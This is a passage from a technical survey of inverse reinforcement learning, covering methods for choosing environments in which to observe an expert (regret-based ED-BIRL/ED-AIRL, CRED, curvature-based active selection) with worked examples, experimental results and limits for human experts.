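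The Rob-ReL algorithm handles only this kind of comparison between two policies. It needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) demonstrations for each policy, where H is the length of an episode and ξ is the margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. No policy can do better than optimal under any reward, so ξ is zero if the learner assumes a perfect expert. The guarantee therefore applies only if the learner allows for some suboptimality in the expert.

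*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* replaces the worst case with an average. It gives an explicit formula for the centroid of a bounded part of the feasible set and plans with that centroid. In the corridor, planning with the average value of y always sends the agent to x, which leaves a possible loss of 0.226.

The learner can also use the uninformativeness to tell when more data of the same kind will not help. The uninformativeness is zero for predicting what the person with the umbrella will carry in another city, because her policy in one city is enough. If the task is instead to decide whether she should move to a sunnier city, the uninformativeness is large, and watching her for longer does not reduce it unless the learner sees her make a choice that affects how much sun she gets.

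## Designing environments where the current reward estimate would do worst

A learner can decide where to watch the expert next by calculating how much reward it might lose in each environment because of its remaining uncertainty. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the learner request a demonstration in the environment where an agent acting on the learner's current beliefs would lose the most reward on average. Their 2022 version covers small problems with known transition rules, and the 2024 version adds an algorithm for simulated robots and other continuous tasks.

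### Bayesian regret

Suppose an agent follows a policy π in an environment with transition rules T. If the true reward is R, the agent loses V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T), the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. The learner does not know R, so it averages this loss over its posterior P. The average is the Bayesian regret:

BR(T, π) = E_R∼P [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

The learner then chooses the environment

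T* = argmax_T min_π BR(T, π).

Because of the inner minimum, an environment scores high only if the learner expects a large loss there even from the policy that suits its beliefs best. As Ramachandran and Amir showed, that policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward R̄, so the score of an environment simplifies to

E_R∼P [V*(R, T)] − V*(R̄, T).

Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information, the average amount an agent in T would gain by learning the true reward before acting. No demonstration can be worth more than that to such an agent, so the score is an upper bound on the expected myopic gain of Cohn and colleagues.

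Kleine Buening and colleagues gave an example in their conference talk with two candidate rewards, R₁ with probability 0.3 and R₂ with probability 0.7, and a discount of 0.9. In the first maze, one route earns 0.9^6 = 0.531 under both candidates, and neither allows more. The score is zero. In the second maze, the best route for R₂ still earns 0.531, but it earns nothing under R₁, for which the best route earns 0.9^12 = 0.282. An agent that follows the average reward takes the route for R₂ and loses 0.282 if R₁ is true. The score is 0.3 × 0.282 = 0.085, so the learner picks the second maze. (The slide prints 0.06.)

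In the corridor, the score is highest at an intermediate length. Suppose x is worth 1, y is worth 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the agent starts in cell 1, next to y. The six-step corridor scores zero because x is the better goal whichever value y has, and a twenty-step corridor scores zero because y is always better. The ten-step corridor scores 0.035, and the best length, twelve steps, scores 0.074. At twelve steps, x is worth 0.349 from cell 1, almost the same as the average value of y, and whichever goal the agent picks, it has a 50% chance of losing about 0.15.

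### What a score of zero guarantees

If one policy were optimal for every candidate reward, it would have no regret. A positive score therefore means that no single behaviour by a perfect expert would be optimal for all the candidates.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the score is zero in every available environment, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them. This holds because a loss is never negative, so an average loss of zero means that the agent loses nothing under any reward that still has positive probability. This includes the true reward, unless it had zero probability under the learner's prior.

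The average reward may still differ from the true one. Suppose y is really worth 0.5 and a perfect expert starts in cell 1. The expert goes to x in the eight-step corridor and to y in the nine-step corridor, so the learner knows that y is worth between 0.478 and 0.531. Every corridor now scores zero, because none has a threshold in that range. The guarantee covers corridors but not, for example, an environment in which the agent can gamble on reaching x.

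A learner that models the expert as Boltzmann-rational never rules out a candidate completely, so in practice its scores get small without reaching zero. Markov's inequality still gives a weaker guarantee. If an environment's score is at most ε, the posterior probability that the agent loses more than ε/δ there is at most δ. For instance, if the score is 0.01, the agent has at most a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1.

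### Regret or uncertainty

Kleine Buening and colleagues chose regret over measures of uncertainty such as entropy because some uncertainty is harmless. If no optimal policy visits a certain state in any available environment, demonstrations that reveal its reward waste the expert's time. Regret also steers the learner away from broken environments. When walls cut the agent off from everything of value, all policies earn about the same and the score is close to zero. (Such a maze is not always useless, since Villin and colleagues found that an entropy-regularised expert's aimless wandering in it shows that the reachable cells are equally rewarding.)

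Other methods choose environments using measures of information instead. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) considers a designer who writes a reward function for each new environment. The learner proposes the environment that it expects will leave the least entropy in its beliefs. He and Dragan reason that an agent that knows the true reward has no regret. *AMBER*, a 2024 workshop paper by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, presents an algorithm that generates environments by maximising entropy, which Villin and colleagues describe as the entropy of the expert's behaviour. Nitschke and colleagues report that the algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test their rule against an entropy-based one.

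A small example shows how the criteria can lead to different choices. A delivery robot believes its owner is equally likely to prefer the red path or the blue one, though only by 0.02. It also believes there is a 10% chance that she minds robots on her lawn. Crossing the lawn saves time worth 0.2, but if she minds, it also does harm worth 1. The robot can ask her to demonstrate at a fork between the two paths or at the edge of the lawn. The table compares the two environments for a perfect expert and for a Boltzmann-rational one with a constant of 10.

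| | Fork | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regret | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Entropy of a perfect expert's choice (bits) | 1 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of a noisy expert's choice (bits) | 1 | 0.74 |
| Information about the reward in a noisy expert's choice (bits) | 0.007 | 0.26 |

If the expert is perfect, the entropy of her choice equals the information it gives the learner. Both are higher at the fork, while regret is higher on the lawn, where a mistake matters. If the expert is noisy, entropy is still higher at the fork, but she takes her preferred path there only 55% of the time, so the learner finds out almost nothing. Information gain is then higher on the lawn, as regret is. Because noisy experts are least reliable when little is at stake, much of the conflict between regret and information disappears if the learner subtracts the expert's own randomness from the entropy, as Bajgar and colleagues do.

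Regret depends on how large the learner thinks the rewards might be. If the possible harm to the lawn were 0.3 instead of 1, crossing it would leave the owner 0.1 worse off overall, and the lawn's score would fall to 0.01, the same as the fork's.

### Sampling the posterior: ED-BIRL

The first algorithm, ED-BIRL, applies the rule with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In each round the learner samples rewards from its posterior, finds the environment with the highest score for that sample, observes the expert there and updates the posterior. Demonstrations from different environments are easy to combine because the learner only has to calculate the Boltzmann probability of each observed action under the transition rules of the environment where the expert took it. The learner can infer the Boltzmann constant along with the reward, but only if the prior fixes the scale of the rewards.

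The number of possible environments can be enormous. In one of their tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities in each of 50 states, which makes about 6 × 10⁵⁸ environments. When the choices in different states are independent, as they are here, the learner can search state by state with a version of value iteration:

1. Keep a running estimate of every state's value under each sampled reward, V_R, and under the average reward, V_R̄.
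2. In each state s, pick the transition probabilities T_s with the largest value of E_R[max_a T_s,a · V_R] − max_b T_s,b · V_R̄, where T_s,a · V is the average value of the next state after action a.
3. Recalculate the values with these choices and repeat until they settle.

One pass compares only 750 sets of probabilities. The result is approximate, because making one state as confusing as possible can discourage the agent from going there. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1.5 or enter a room with two doors, and does not know which door is better. In one version of the room the doors lead to 1 and 0, and in the other to 2 and 1.6. Ignoring discounting, the regret inside the room is 0.5 in the first version and 0.2 in the second, so the search chooses the first. But the agent would then take the 1.5 instead of entering, so the regret from the start would be zero, compared with 0.2 for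 the second version.

If the learner has only simulators, it must test environments one at a time. In each environment, it trains one policy for its best guess at the reward and one for each candidate reward. It then adds up how much worse the first policy does under each candidate than the policy trained for that candidate. To save time, it can test a random subset of the environments. The subset can change each round, so a laboratory does not have to build all its environments in advance.

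### Replacing the posterior: ED-AIRL

Sampling a posterior is too slow for problems with continuous states, so the second algorithm, ED-AIRL, uses a handful of separately fitted rewards instead. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a policy, while training the policy to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Inside the classifier is a function

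f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, g serves as the reward, while h is a potential that absorbs the shaping.

To learn from several environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues train a separate policy and classifier for each one. The classifiers share g, but each has its own h. This matches the formula of Cao and colleagues, in which all environments have the same reward but each has its own value function v. The reward depends only on the state because the same action can have different effects in different environments.

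After k rounds, the learner has k rewards R₁, …, R_k, each fitted to the demonstrations from a single environment, and a joint reward fitted to all the demonstrations. It treats the k separate rewards as equally likely candidates and the joint reward as its best guess. The next environment is the one where a policy trained on the joint reward loses the most, averaged over the k candidates.

The spread of these candidates is a crude substitute for uncertainty. In a true posterior, a candidate loses probability when later demonstrations contradict it, but here R₁ keeps its full weight. Suppose the learner fits y = 0.1 after the six-step corridor. In the ten-step corridor, the expert then steps from cell 1 onto y, and the second and joint estimates both put y at 0.48. The ten-step corridor still scores 0.165, even though the expert has just shown the learner what to do there. That score is half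 of the 0.33 that an agent stepping onto y would lose if y were worth 0.1.

### The lava maze

The 2024 paper illustrates ED-BIRL with a maze that contains three goals worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the expert heads for the nearest goal. In each round, the learner could add, move or remove obstacles, but not goals or lava, and received two demonstrations. After three rounds, its average reward estimate showed all three goals and most of the lava.

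A learner that watched the expert three times in the same maze found only the nearest of the three goals. Random mazes, in which each cell had a 30% chance of containing an obstacle, also failed to reveal all three, and some walled the expert in. Kleine Buening and colleagues then made the test easier for the random method by keeping the area around the start free of obstacles and allowing eight rounds, but it still missed goals.

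In a second layout, vertical strips of lava made it hard to draw the expert to the right-hand side. ED-BIRL again found all three goals in three rounds, because each new maze sent the expert to a goal that the learner had not yet found. It located the lower part of the lava less precisely, but that part matters less to an agent.

These results are pictures of individual runs. The 50-state test reports averages, but over only five random problems. In each of ten rounds, the learner chose an environment and saw one demonstration in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained agents on the inferred reward in 500 new environments. Throughout the ten rounds, these agents lost less than agents whose reward was inferred from random environments or from a single fixed one. ED-BIRL even did slightly better in the original environment than a learner that had spent all ten rounds there.

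### Continuous tasks

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL in 2024 on a continuous maze with several targets and on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a snake-like swimmer and a four-legged ant. For each task they built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. The mazes differed in their walls, and the robots' environments differed in gravity and body shape.

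Every method used 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL spread them over ten mazes or five robot environments, starting with the unmodified one. The main baseline did the same but picked the other environments at random. Ordinary AIRL took all 50 from the unmodified environment. So did behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier. These two imitation methods learn a policy without inferring a transferable reward. A third imitation method, RIME, learned a single policy from randomly chosen environments.

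To test a reward, the researchers trained a new policy on it in each test environment. For the imitation methods, they tested the policy already learned. The table gives average test scores and their standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The averages are over five runs for the maze and ten for the robots.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
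|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 | 69 ± 1 |

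(The paper's main table gives −6 for behavioural cloning on Hopper, which looks like a copying error from GAIL's results on HalfCheetah. The appendix has 27.)

Designed environments beat random ones by 18 points in the maze and 16 on Swimmer, but trailed by 4 on Hopper and 5 on HalfCheetah. The standard errors of these differences are about 12, 13, 6 and 17, so no difference reaches two standard errors. Averaged over the four tasks, the advantage is 6 points with a standard error of 6. These results are compatible with either a useful gain from choosing environments or no gain.

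The evidence from the demonstration environments is somewhat better. ED-AIRL scored 68 against 52 in the maze and 80 against 45 on Swimmer, and both differences are close to two standard errors. The learner's choice of mazes also made sense. In all five runs, it avoided three mazes, of which two were uninformative (including one where the agent could not move) and the third closely resembled the unmodified maze. A learner that picked nine mazes at random would, on average, pick between one and two of these three.

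The results give stronger evidence for using several environments than for choosing them carefully. On Hopper, both methods that used several environments beat ordinary AIRL by about 20 points, more than three standard errors. In the maze, AIRL did not noticeably improve with extra demonstrations in one environment, while ED-AIRL improved until it levelled off at about 65 after 25 demonstrations.

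The rewards inferred in the maze suggest why. The expert in the unmodified maze collected the targets from right to left, and AIRL's reward favoured that order. When a wall blocked the right-hand target, the reward penalised an agent for collecting the others. ED-AIRL's reward favoured no particular order and still encouraged the agent to collect the remaining targets when some were out of reach.

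On Swimmer, plain imitation performed best by a wide margin. The changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected the copied policies, so there was little to gain from inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning scored 130, so its policy did better in the test environments than the experts trained there, who were evidently some way from optimal.

Imitation also performed best on Ant, where every policy trained on an inferred reward did worse than random actions. AIRL was already known to fail on the standard version of this task. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept that version to test whether more environments would help, but adding them did not help. They describe AIRL as generally unstable, and this instability may also explain some of the large standard errors.

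### The price of choosing

ED-AIRL saves the expert's time but requires a great deal of computation. With k candidates, the learner trains k + 1 policies in every environment it considers. Kleine Buening and colleagues used five environments per round for the robots and ten for the maze. If the learner repeats all the training each time, choosing four environments after the first takes 70 training runs, and choosing nine mazes takes 540. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds. A robot experiment with five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine. Choosing environments at random requires no training.

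The learner can avoid some of this work by storing the policies it trains. The candidate from the first round never changes, so the learner needs to train that candidate's best policy in a given environment only once. If the list of environments is fixed, each later round adds only two policies per environment, one for the newest candidate and one for the new best guess, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. ED-BIRL cannot save work this way because it draws new rewards from the posterior every round.

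In *CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the learner asks people which of two robot trajectories they prefer, and designs the environment in which the trajectories take place. A few parameters describe each environment, such as wind strength or the positions of objects on a table. To avoid testing every environment, the learner uses those it has already tested to estimate how informative a comparison would be at other settings, then tries a setting where the estimate is high or uncertain. For each environment it tries, it samples several rewards from its probability distribution over rewards, generates a good trajectory for each, and keeps the pair whose comparison would be most informative. In simulations and a user study, *CRED* inferred rewards more accurately and from fewer comparisons than earlier methods.

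### How many demonstrations are enough

Amin and Singh bound the number of demonstrations for their volume rule, but Kleine Buening and colleagues give no such bound for their method. One can be derived directly in the simplest case, where the expert is perfect, the transitions are deterministic and every demonstration begins in the same state. After a demonstration in an environment, the expert's path is optimal under every reward that remains possible, so an agent can follow it without regret and the environment's score drops to zero. The learner therefore reaches zero regret everywhere after at most one demonstration per environment, but trying all the environments in any order would achieve the same.

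With a noisy expert, even this weak bound fails, because a demonstration can raise the score. Suppose the owner in the lawn example walks around the lawn instead of across it. She would do this 12% of the time even if she did not mind robots on it, so the probability that she minds rises from 10% to 48%. The robot should now stay off the lawn, but it has a 52% chance of giving up a harmless shortcut worth 0.2. The score rises from 0.08 to 0.10, so the learner has more reason to ask for another demonstration in the same place.

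## Choosing from a fixed list of environments with a guarantee

The regret rule of 2024 has no bound on the number of demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues have since proved such a bound for a different way of choosing environments. In each round, their learner picks an environment from a fixed list and observes one or more demonstrations there. It looks for a single reward that lets an agent planning with it lose little in every environment on the list.

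The expert is entropy-regularised, and each episode lasts H steps. The learner knows the size of the entropy bonus and the transition rules of every environment. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must find the weights θ. In a small problem, this form can represent any reward because every state-action pair can have its own feature. An agent's loss includes both the reward and the entropy bonus.

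### The curvature matrix

Suppose a building has two rooms. The expert can take x in the first room or y in the second, and in either room it can instead leave with nothing. Each demonstration is a single choice. The two environments differ only in the room where the expert starts, which Villin and colleagues count as part of the dynamics. Let x be worth 0 and y be worth 0.5, and let η, one divided by the weight of the entropy bonus, be 4.

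The expert then takes x half the time and y 88% of the time. Raising the value of x by 0.01 would raise the probability of taking it by 1 percentage point. The same increase for y would add only 0.42 points, because the expert already takes y most of the time. The value of x affects the expert's choice only in the first room, and the value of y only in the second.

The curvature matrix records these sensitivities, with one row and one column for each unknown weight. The first environment's matrix has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, the second's has 0 and 0.42, and all other entries are zero. In general, the matrix H_P(θ) of an environment P contains the second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. The first derivatives are the amounts of each feature that the expert expects to collect, so the second derivatives measure how fast those amounts change with the weights.

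The learner can calculate the matrix by simulation, using

H_P(θ) = η E[A Aᵀ].

For each action in a simulated episode, the learner computes how much the action changed the features the expert could expect to collect from then on. A is the sum of these changes over the episode, and E is the average over many episodes. If the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, the matrix is η times the covariance of the features collected. With random transitions, that covariance would also include variation due to chance, which carries no information about the reward.

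If the curvature in some direction is zero, changing the reward in that direction leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the reward's component in that direction. The remaining directions form the environment's identifiable subspace, which is x for the first room and y for the second. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the zero directions do not depend on the true reward. The learner can therefore find them before seeing any demonstration, by simulating an agent that acts at random. The subspaces of all the listed environments together span a joint subspace, whose dimension d_U is 2 in the example.

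### From curvature to a confidence ellipse

The learner estimates the reward by looking for weights under which an optimal agent would collect the same features as the expert did. If the expert takes x in 6 out of 10 demonstrations, the estimate for x is 0.101, the value at which the expert would take x 60% of the time. When transitions are random, chance could also shift the estimate in directions that the environment does not reveal, so the learner first removes those directions from the data.

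For a single fixed environment, *Fast Rates* shows that the curvature-weighted squared error of such an estimate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the transitions are deterministic, no estimator can achieve a faster rate. Villin and colleagues extend the result to environments the learner chooses based on earlier demonstrations.

After n₁ demonstrations in the first room and n₂ in the second, their confidence region is

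n₁(x̂ − x)² + 0.42 n₂(ŷ − y)² ≤ β².

This is an ellipse around the estimate (x̂, ŷ). After nine demonstrations in the first room and one in the second, it is 4.6 times as wide in y as in x. With more than two unknowns it becomes an ellipsoid, whose shape comes from H_k, the sum of the curvature matrices of the k environments chosen so far. The squared radius β² is about 40(d*/m) log(3ηd*km/δ), where m is the number of demonstrations per round and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The effective dimension d* equals d_U/η if the starting state and transitions are deterministic, and can be larger if they are random.

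The curvature matrix also determines how much an error costs. If the estimate for y is slightly wrong, an agent in the second room loses about half of 0.42(ŷ − y)², and an agent in the first room loses nothing. The learner can therefore compare what an environment responds to with what it has already learned:

g_k(P) = max_v (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀH_k v),

where v runs over the directions in the joint subspace. Villin and colleagues call this the information gain of P. Once the confidence region is valid, an agent's loss in P is at most g_k(P)β². The environment with the most left to reveal is therefore also the one with the largest bound on the loss.

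### Cycle first, then choose

The algorithm has two phases:

1. For the first n₀ rounds, cycle through the list, watching the expert in each environment in turn.
2. Fit the reward to all demonstrations so far.
3. Calculate every environment's curvature matrix and information gain at the fitted reward.
4. Watch the expert in the environment with the largest gain, then return to step 2.

Suppose the list contains nine environments that start in the first room and one that starts in the second. After one cycle, the accumulated curvature is 9 for x and 0.42 for y. The gain is 1/9 in the first room and 0.42/0.42 = 1 in the second. The learner spends its next eight rounds in the second room, which lowers the gain there to 1/9. It then divides its time equally between the rooms.

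With 1,000 demonstrations, the active learner gets about 500 in each room, while a learner that only cycles gets 900 in the first and 100 in the second. In large samples, the average loss in a room is about 1/(2η) divided by the number of demonstrations there. The worst loss is therefore 0.00025 for the active learner and 0.00125 for the cycling one, which would need 5,000 demonstrations to reach 0.00025. The curvature of 0.42 does not affect these figures because it makes y harder to learn but also reduces the loss from errors in y, and the two effects cancel.

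### Why the proof needs the first phase

The curvature depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. If the learner has seen only one choice in the second room, and the expert took y, the best fit is the largest value allowed. If that value is 1, the learner calculates a curvature of 0.07 instead of 0.42. In this example the error would cancel out because the gain divides one wrong curvature by another. But when environments reveal overlapping combinations of weights, such an error can change how the environments rank.

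*Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same difficulty in choosing which examples to have labelled. Its method labels a small random sample to get a rough estimate, then uses that estimate to choose the rest. A single round of choosing is enough to come close to the best possible accuracy. The method can skip the random sample in linear regression, because there the information in a label does not depend on the unknown weights.

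Villin and colleagues prove that if the estimate is within 1/R of the true weights, the curvature at the estimate is within a factor of e of the true curvature. Here R = ηB H(H + 1), and B is the largest possible length of a feature vector. In the two rooms R is 8, so an error of up to 0.125 is acceptable. The first phase must continue until the accumulated curvature in the least explored direction is at least 2R²β², with β² calculated for the whole budget.

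The first phase takes about 208,000 demonstrations even with just one environment for each room in the list, H = 1 and δ = 0.1, assuming it may use up to half the budget. In the paper's experiments, which used 100 demonstrations, H is 100 and η is 20, so R is 202,000. Since no demonstration can add more than ηH²B² to the curvature in any direction, the condition cannot hold before about 16 million demonstrations.

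The exact length of the first phase depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the reward, but it contains the factor e^R (for weights of length at most 1), so it is useless here. In their tests, they instead spent a third of the budget on cycling.

### The transfer bound

After n rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent's loss in every listed environment is at most of order

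d* d_U log(nm) log(ηd*nm/δ) / (nm).

This requires the first phase to end within the first half of the rounds. The denominator nm is the total number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the bound, ignoring logarithms. The length of the list affects how long the first phase takes but does not appear in the bound.

The proof uses the determinant of the accumulated curvature matrix, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid shrinks. In the two rooms, the determinant is 0.42 n₁n₂. Watching the expert in an environment with gain g multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + g. For example, a second demonstration in the second room, where the gain is 1, doubles it. Each demonstration adds a limited amount of curvature, so the determinant cannot grow faster than the number of rounds raised to the power d_U. Therefore, if the learner always picks the environment with the largest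 gain, the largest gain left after k rounds of active choice is of order d_U log(k)/k.

For a learner that only cycles through the list, the same analysis gives a bound of order d*|P|/(nm), where |P| is the number of environments. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only if the list is longer than d_U. The bound for active choice seems loose. If d rooms like those in the example share N demonstrations equally, the loss in each is about d/(2ηN), which is proportional to d, whereas the bound with deterministic transitions grows with the square of d_U.

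Rearranging an environment may take more effort than collecting another demonstration in it. The bound allows for this, because the learner can request up to ηd*H² demonstrations per round without weakening the rate. With episodes of 100 steps, this limit is at least 10,000 demonstrations per round.

### Environments outside the list

A second theorem covers all other environments with the same states, actions and reward. The loss there has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, as before. The second is a bias of order g⊥B_θ², where B_θ is the largest possible length of θ and g⊥ is the new environment's curvature in the directions that no listed environment reveals.

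If every environment on the list starts in the first room, the learner gets no information about y. If it leaves y at 0, an agent in the second room takes y half the time instead of 88% of the time and loses 0.108, however many demonstrations the learner has seen. Adding an environment that starts in the second room would remove this bias, but choosing well from the existing list cannot.

If the list reveals every direction that matters in the new environment, the bias is zero. Otherwise, the theorem's hidden constant can grow exponentially with R, so the theorem shows what the loss depends on but does not give a usable figure for it. However, unlike the coupled method in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the theorem does not require the expert to visit everything that matters in the new environment.

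### Four kinds of list

The first experiments used lists of ten deterministic environments with 20 states and five actions. The reward had 100 weights, one for each state and action. The learner saw one demonstration per round for 100 rounds, and Villin and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random seeds. To build the lists, they used an evolutionary search based on the subspace angles of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. It produced four kinds:

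- equivalent environments, which all reveal the same directions;
- similar ones, between which rewards transfer well;
- uniformly diverse ones, which are meant to be about equally different from each other;
- arbitrarily diverse ones, where some resemble each other and others are isolated.

In the equivalent lists, choosing environments did not improve results, and copying the expert's policy worked about as well as inferring a reward. In the uniformly diverse lists, the active learner chose all ten environments about equally often, much as it would have by cycling through them. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, it mostly chose environments from which rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the single most isolated environment.

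The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions. RIME again learned from several environments, while GAIL and behavioural cloning learned from one.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling for a third of the rounds, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
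| Regret-based choice (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With uniformly diverse lists, nearly all the benefit comes from using several environments. Cycling cuts the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice lowers it only to 2.86. The choice of environment matters more with arbitrarily diverse lists. Cycling barely improves on behavioural cloning there, while active choice from the start cuts the loss by a further 36% and does 24% better than the regret-based rule.

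The small gain in the uniformly diverse lists may have another cause. These lists were hardly more diverse than the similar ones, as measured by the second principal angle between environments. The target angle was 45 degrees, but the search reached an average of less than 2, compared with 33 in the arbitrarily diverse lists.

The proof requires the first phase, in which the learner cycles through the list, but this phase made the results worse. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, the learner's final loss in the listed environments rose with the number of rounds it spent cycling. Cycling for a third of the rounds raised the loss by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice covers the unknown directions early on without a cycling phase. Their program adds a small amount of curvature in every identifiable direction to make the gain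 well defined at the start. An environment that reveals something entirely new then gets a very high score.

The winning version of the rule adds up log(1 + gain) over all directions, whereas the version described above uses only the direction with the largest gain. The theorem holds for both, but in the arbitrarily diverse lists the summed version had a loss of 12.63 in unseen environments, compared with 15.23 for the single-direction version. If every matrix had only one informative direction and did not depend on the reward, both versions would be equivalent to greedy D-optimal design, a standard statistical method that chooses experiments to maximise the determinant of the information matrix.

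### A hundred mazes

The second experiment used lists of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. All the mazes in a list had the same three goals, where the agent earned a reward for each step it waited. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal. In the rest, the shortest path to a goal ranged from 4 to about 44 steps.

Active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. With the first phase, the learner caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active choice also beat cycling and the regret-based rule on lists of 5 and 20 mazes.

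The theorem does not predict this advantage. The reward has 245 weights, one for each cell and action. A maze with every cell in reach reveals every direction in the space of weights except a constant shift, because the 100-step limit on episodes removes the other ambiguities. So d_U is 244 if the list contains one such maze, and the bound for active choice is then worse than the bound for cycling through 100 mazes. But many of these directions have so little curvature that a learner would need a huge number of demonstrations to estimate them from that maze alone. Active choice helps because other mazes reveal the same directions with fewer demonstrations.

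Villin and colleagues also tested a version that chooses all the environments in advance. It calculates the curvature as if every reward were zero, which amounts to assuming that the expert wanders at random. This version worked fairly well on the lists of ten environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling, probably because the real expert walks to a goal and waits there, and so visits far fewer cells than a wanderer would.

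### Are unsolvable mazes informative?

The active rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues, including joint first author Villin, had written in 2024 that unsolvable mazes provide no information.

The main difference is the model of the expert. An entropy-regularised expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, because all reachable cells are equally rewarding and randomness earns a bonus. With five actions and η = 20, the bonus is at most 0.08 per step. If waiting in one of those cells earned a reward of 0.1 per step, the expert would spend most of the episode there. A hundred steps of wandering are therefore good evidence that no reachable cell has a reward that large. In a solvable maze, the same expert walks to a goal and stays, which reveals little about the cells it never visits.

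The curvature also shows that experts respond most strongly to small changes in the reward when they are indifferent. In the two rooms it was 1 for x, where the expert was indifferent, and 0.42 for y, where it had a clear preference.

A perfect expert with no entropy bonus may do anything when all cells are equally rewarding. It might stand still for the whole episode, which would fit equal rewards but also a preference for the cell it stands in. The regret-based rule also does not favor such a maze once the learner is fairly sure that the reachable cells are equally rewarding.

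The expert model explains only part of the disagreement. The simulated expert in the 2024 study was Boltzmann-rational and chose at random between equally good actions, so its wandering also gave evidence about the cells it could reach. But some of the random mazes in that study walled the expert in, and in one of the continuous mazes the agent could not move at all. An agent that cannot move reveals nothing under either model, and the curvature is zero. The 2024 claim is right about that maze but too strong for an open maze where only the goals are out of reach.

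### Limits

All the tests used problems small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly. The learner needs such a policy for every environment on the list. It already computes these policies when it fits the reward, so choosing the next environment takes little extra work, unlike under the regret-based rule. A long list of large environments would still require a lot of computation. Villin and colleagues suggest training one policy that takes the environment's dynamics as an input.

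The reward must also be linear in features the learner knows. For larger problems, they propose using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tested this.

The tests used simulated experts that followed the assumed model exactly, with the same η as the learner. A somewhat different η or a slightly different reward adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The theory does not cover perfect experts. A large η can approximate them, but R grows in proportion to η, and the curvature that the first phase must accumulate grows even faster.

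## What changes when the expert is a person

Simulated experts make mistakes at random, at a rate that is usually given to the learning algorithm. People also make systematic mistakes. They may plan only a few steps ahead, misjudge probabilities or act out of habit. If the algorithm's model of the expert does not account for a mistake, the algorithm will treat it as a preference.

Suppose a person in the corridor notices only goals that are at most three steps away. To her, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.2, and she always starts in cell 1, next to y. In corridors of up to four steps, she notices both goals and walks to x. In longer ones, she notices only y and steps onto it. A learner that assumes she is a perfect expert infers from the four-step corridor that y is worth less than 0.9² = 0.81, and from the five-step corridor that it is worth more than 0.9³ = 0.729. Her behavior at every other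 length is consistent with these bounds, so the learner's estimate stays at about four times the true value.

A demonstration from cell 2 of the six-step corridor reveals the error. Goal x is four steps away, so the expert goes to y, which a perfect expert would do only if y were worth more than 0.81. No reward is now consistent with her being a perfect expert. The learner can infer that its model of her is wrong, but not which model should replace it.

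### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

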